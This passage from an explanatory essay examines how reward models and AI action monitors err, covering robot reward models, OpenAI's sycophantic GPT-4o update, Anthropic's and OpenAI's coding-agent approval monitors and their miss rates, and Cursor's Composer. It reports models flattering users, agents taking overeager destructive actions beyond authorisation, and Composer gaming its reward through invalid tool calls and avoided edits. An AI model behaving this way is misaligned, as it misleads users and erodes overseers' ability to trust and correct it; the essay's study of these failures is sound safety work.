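If the check predicts trouble, training more gently only delays it, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as the agent moved away from its starting policy. Luo and colleagues instead removed the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images showed both drawers closed.

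This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Three training runs with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true result. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking layout where they had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, agents trained with the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the agents trained with ordinary Robometer scores.

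Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. Two simpler fixes failed. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also penalised successful attempts, which often nudged the other drawers. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction made it worse at separating successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.19.

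The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects the task involves, but no labels. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent might be to restore the original tests before scoring a patch, so that deleting the leap-day test doesn't raise the agent's score. That works only if the developer can say which files the agent had no reason to change.

### What the two reward models learned from

RoboReward's training set contains 45,072 examples, each consisting of a video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. Most of the original videos are successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues made failures out of them by cutting some videos short and giving others a new instruction that the robot had not carried out. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to clean the pot, with a score of 1. Language models wrote and checked the new instructions. Another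 7,337 training examples came from RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that people scored.

The relabelled examples included wrong-object cases. The guidance for a score of 1 gives the example of a robot that handled a completely different object from the one in the instruction. For scores of 3 and 4, the new instruction had to keep the same main object, and the guidance forbids changing "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door", which is a sensible way to avoid partial credit for the wrong door. But the guidance doesn't require the contrast that matters here, in which the robot does the right action to another object of the same kind. Such an example would appear only if the language model happened to choose it for a low score.

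Training on the cut and relabelled examples reduced the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model's average error on its own benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85. On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, which contains real failures, the error was 0.81 with the examples and 0.80 without them. The failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same cutting and relabelling process as the training data, so they probably leave out the same cases as the training data does.

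Robometer's training set is much larger, with about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Some 140,000 come from collections that include both successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. Liang and colleagues also created failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards, and by pairing a video with the instruction for a different task. In the mismatched pairs, the correct progress score is zero throughout. In half of these pairs, the video and instruction come from the same dataset, so that the model can't rely on differences in the setting.

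So Robometer's training data, too, included robots doing something other than what the instruction asked. It also included RoboReward's relabelled examples and 2,254 trajectories that Liang and colleagues chose partly because many of the scenes contain several similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. But those 2,254 trajectories are only 0.2% of the data. Two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in more than one object, so a model can often reject a mismatched instruction and video because, for example, the instruction mentions a drawer and the video shows a cup. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may misjudge failures outside the main patterns in its training data.

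### Missing data or weak perception

Luo and colleagues tested how the instruction affects Robometer's scores by changing the instruction and rescoring the same 3,584 drawer attempts. The columns show average scores for attempts that opened the middle drawer and for those that opened only the upper one.

| Instruction | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
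| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the second instruction, the attempts in the right-hand column had done what was asked, but they still scored lower than the others. Robometer evidently rewards opening a drawer, regardless of which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same mistake, giving average scores of 4.83 to attempts that opened the top drawer and 4.91 to those that opened the middle one.

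Luo and colleagues attribute this to the training data and recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene. The table is consistent with that explanation, because Robometer handles mismatched tasks, which were common in training, better than mismatched drawers, which must have been rare. But the table would look much the same if Robometer couldn't tell the drawers apart in the images, or couldn't connect the word "middle" to a position in them. Vision-language models are known to struggle with spatial relations.

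A small classifier provides better evidence that the problem was missing training data. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 correctly labelled drawer attempts, using features from the agent's own cameras. On the 20,992 attempts where Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, the classifier's was 0.862. This shows that a few hundred suitable labels can teach a very simple model to make the distinction for one task. It doesn't prove that Robometer's images were clear enough, because the classifier used different camera views.

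In the stacking results, Robometer's scores depended mostly on position when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, but more on which cube the robot had stacked when the decoy was blue. The training data were identical, so difficulty seeing the colour difference probably contributed. More labels might not correct this kind of perceptual error in RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues kept the part of the model that processes images fixed during training.

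Missing data is therefore the better explanation for the drawer error, though it is unproven. Researchers could test it by showing the language model underlying Robometer the same eight images and asking which drawer had opened. If it usually answered correctly, poor vision could not be the cause. They could then train Robometer further on pairs that differ only in which object the robot handled, leaving drawers out. An improvement on drawers would show that the missing examples had caused the error, and that the training generalizes to objects absent from the new data.

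## What developers have reported from deployed systems

Luo and colleagues could count wrong-drawer failures directly in their simulator, but a company that releases a model to the public usually learns of an overseer's errors from users, staff or its own monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each published accounts of such errors. The errors occurred in real use and had real consequences, but none of the accounts describes an experiment that changed only the overseer's training data.

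### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

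OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning behind the GPT-4o update, in which several reward signals scored the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users hadn't rated the new answers GPT-4o wrote during training, so a learned model presumably predicted the ratings, but OpenAI doesn't describe one.

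An invented example shows how the primary signal could lose its influence. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The update gives the ratings a quarter of the total weight, and some other change lowers the candid answer's primary score to 0.7.

| Changes made | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
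|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Other change | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.675 |

The flattering answer ranks above the candid one only with both changes. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and it reports that each change in this update had looked beneficial.

Thumbs ratings capture only the immediate reactions of users who choose to rate an answer, and these users may differ from those who don't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like a flattering answer and 400 find it uncomfortable. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second leave a rating, OpenAI receives 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. About 88% of the ratings would be positive, although only 60% of users liked the answer. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this.

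The ratings also leave out what happens later. A user who is encouraged to quit a job may give a thumbs-up within seconds and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI wrote in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A single rating can't show the effect of a hundred agreeable answers in a row, or whether the user would have preferred a franker answer that they weren't shown. The ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

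Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for deployment decisions measured flattery, even though its written guidelines for the model discouraged it. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so they miss many of the same problems as the reward signal. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would probably do well in them.

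The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and added tests for flattery to its release process.

The episode is good evidence that ratings can reward the wrong behaviour and that a trial based on similar ratings can miss it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the flattery the ratings caused, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI would have had to train the update again without the ratings to isolate their effect, and it does not report such a test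 in its accounts.

### Models that approve a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve nearly all these requests, and many seem to do so without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a separate approval model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether each of the riskier actions may run.

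This overseer follows written instructions, which include more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic's documentation tells users to write their own additions in prose too. Anthropic does not report training the overseer on labelled actions, but it did use a set of 52 real dangerous actions to adjust how cautious the overseer should be.

The overseer works in two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and the model then reasons at length about anything the check has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

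| Test set | Error measured | First check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of a project after a vague request to clean up. The deployed system missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions it was tested on (17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%). It could miss a larger share of new actions, because Anthropic tuned the system's first check on the same 52.

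The miss rate on real actions was three times the rate on synthetic ones. Some or all of this gap could come from the kind of danger, because the synthetic set contained only attempts to send data outside, while the real set was defined by overeagerness. If both sets had contained the same kinds of danger, the gap would mean that the synthetic actions were easier to recognise, and that testing only on them would make the overseer look safer than it is.

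Results from OpenAI show that an overseer's miss rate can depend heavily on the kind of danger. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar overseer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on synthetic cases. It missed 9.7% of overeager actions but only 0.7% of actions caused by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read. The 0.7% figure covers three categories of attack. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, the miss rate was 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of those missed actions too minor to block.

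Anthropic's analysis of its overseer's misses suggests that synthetic data may lack ambiguous requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Requests this ambiguous are common in real conversations, but a synthetic example of an attempt to leak a password may contain none. A fairer test of synthetic data would compare real and synthetic cases of the same danger, with equally ambiguous requests.

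The 52 real actions are also a selective sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which an overseer may also find harder to catch.

OpenAI's overseer, Auto-review, also follows a written policy. It considers only actions that need permission to leave the agent's restricted workspace, and it normally sees the agent's messages and tool outputs, according to OpenAI's documentation (*Auto-review*). Anthropic removes both from its overseer's input, partly so that the agent's explanations can't influence the verdict. Including them had worsened Anthropic's results on overeager actions.

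Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues give no miss rate for real dangerous actions, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of them to measure it. This is a problem for any developer, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to label about 52,000 random actions to find 52 dangerous ones.

### Comparing the overseer with people

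In the 99.1% figure, a user's approval counts as the right answer, but users approve dangerous actions too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The gap is very large, though the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were working in a temporary environment and had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

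Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions was flagged, so these figures don't show which mode had the higher rate of such harm across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the model would have found serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

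A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about generalisation. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the overseer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised overseer caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, although they came from the same company as the old ones. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic. Its August figures include no update to the 17%.

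### Discarded attempts at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its agent Composer on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an error caused directly by the choice of training data. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

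Discarding examples of a behaviour protects it from being penalised in training. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer would succeed at a certain task 20% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. A discarded broken call earns 0, so broken calls become a larger share of the attempts. Cursor corrected the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. This was enough here because Cursor knew exactly what the data had left out.

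In a second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions. It did this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a learned model or a fixed formula turned users' reactions into rewards, so these cases are stronger evidence about missing data than about learned overseers.

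They also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users provide the feedback, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent cheats. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the work undone, but less so for flattery, which many users of GPT-4o apparently enjoyed.

### Which errors become public

Companies choose which results to publish, often while promoting a product. They have published some unflattering ones, including OpenAI's account of its own bad decision and Anthropic's 17%. But even an accurate favourable result can be weak evidence of how well an overseer works. Anthropic commissioned a test that made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode or other added safeguards, so auto mode had almost no room to improve on it.

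Developers can't report errors that nobody notices, and some errors take months to trace even when the signs are visible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the number of mentions did not yet seem alarming. OpenAI found the source only after a larger increase in a later model. The source was a reward signal designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers with these words higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI doesn't say what data the reward signal came from.

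The investigation had unusually clear evidence. Answers in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could do far more damage, and would probably be harder to detect because there would be no odd word to count.
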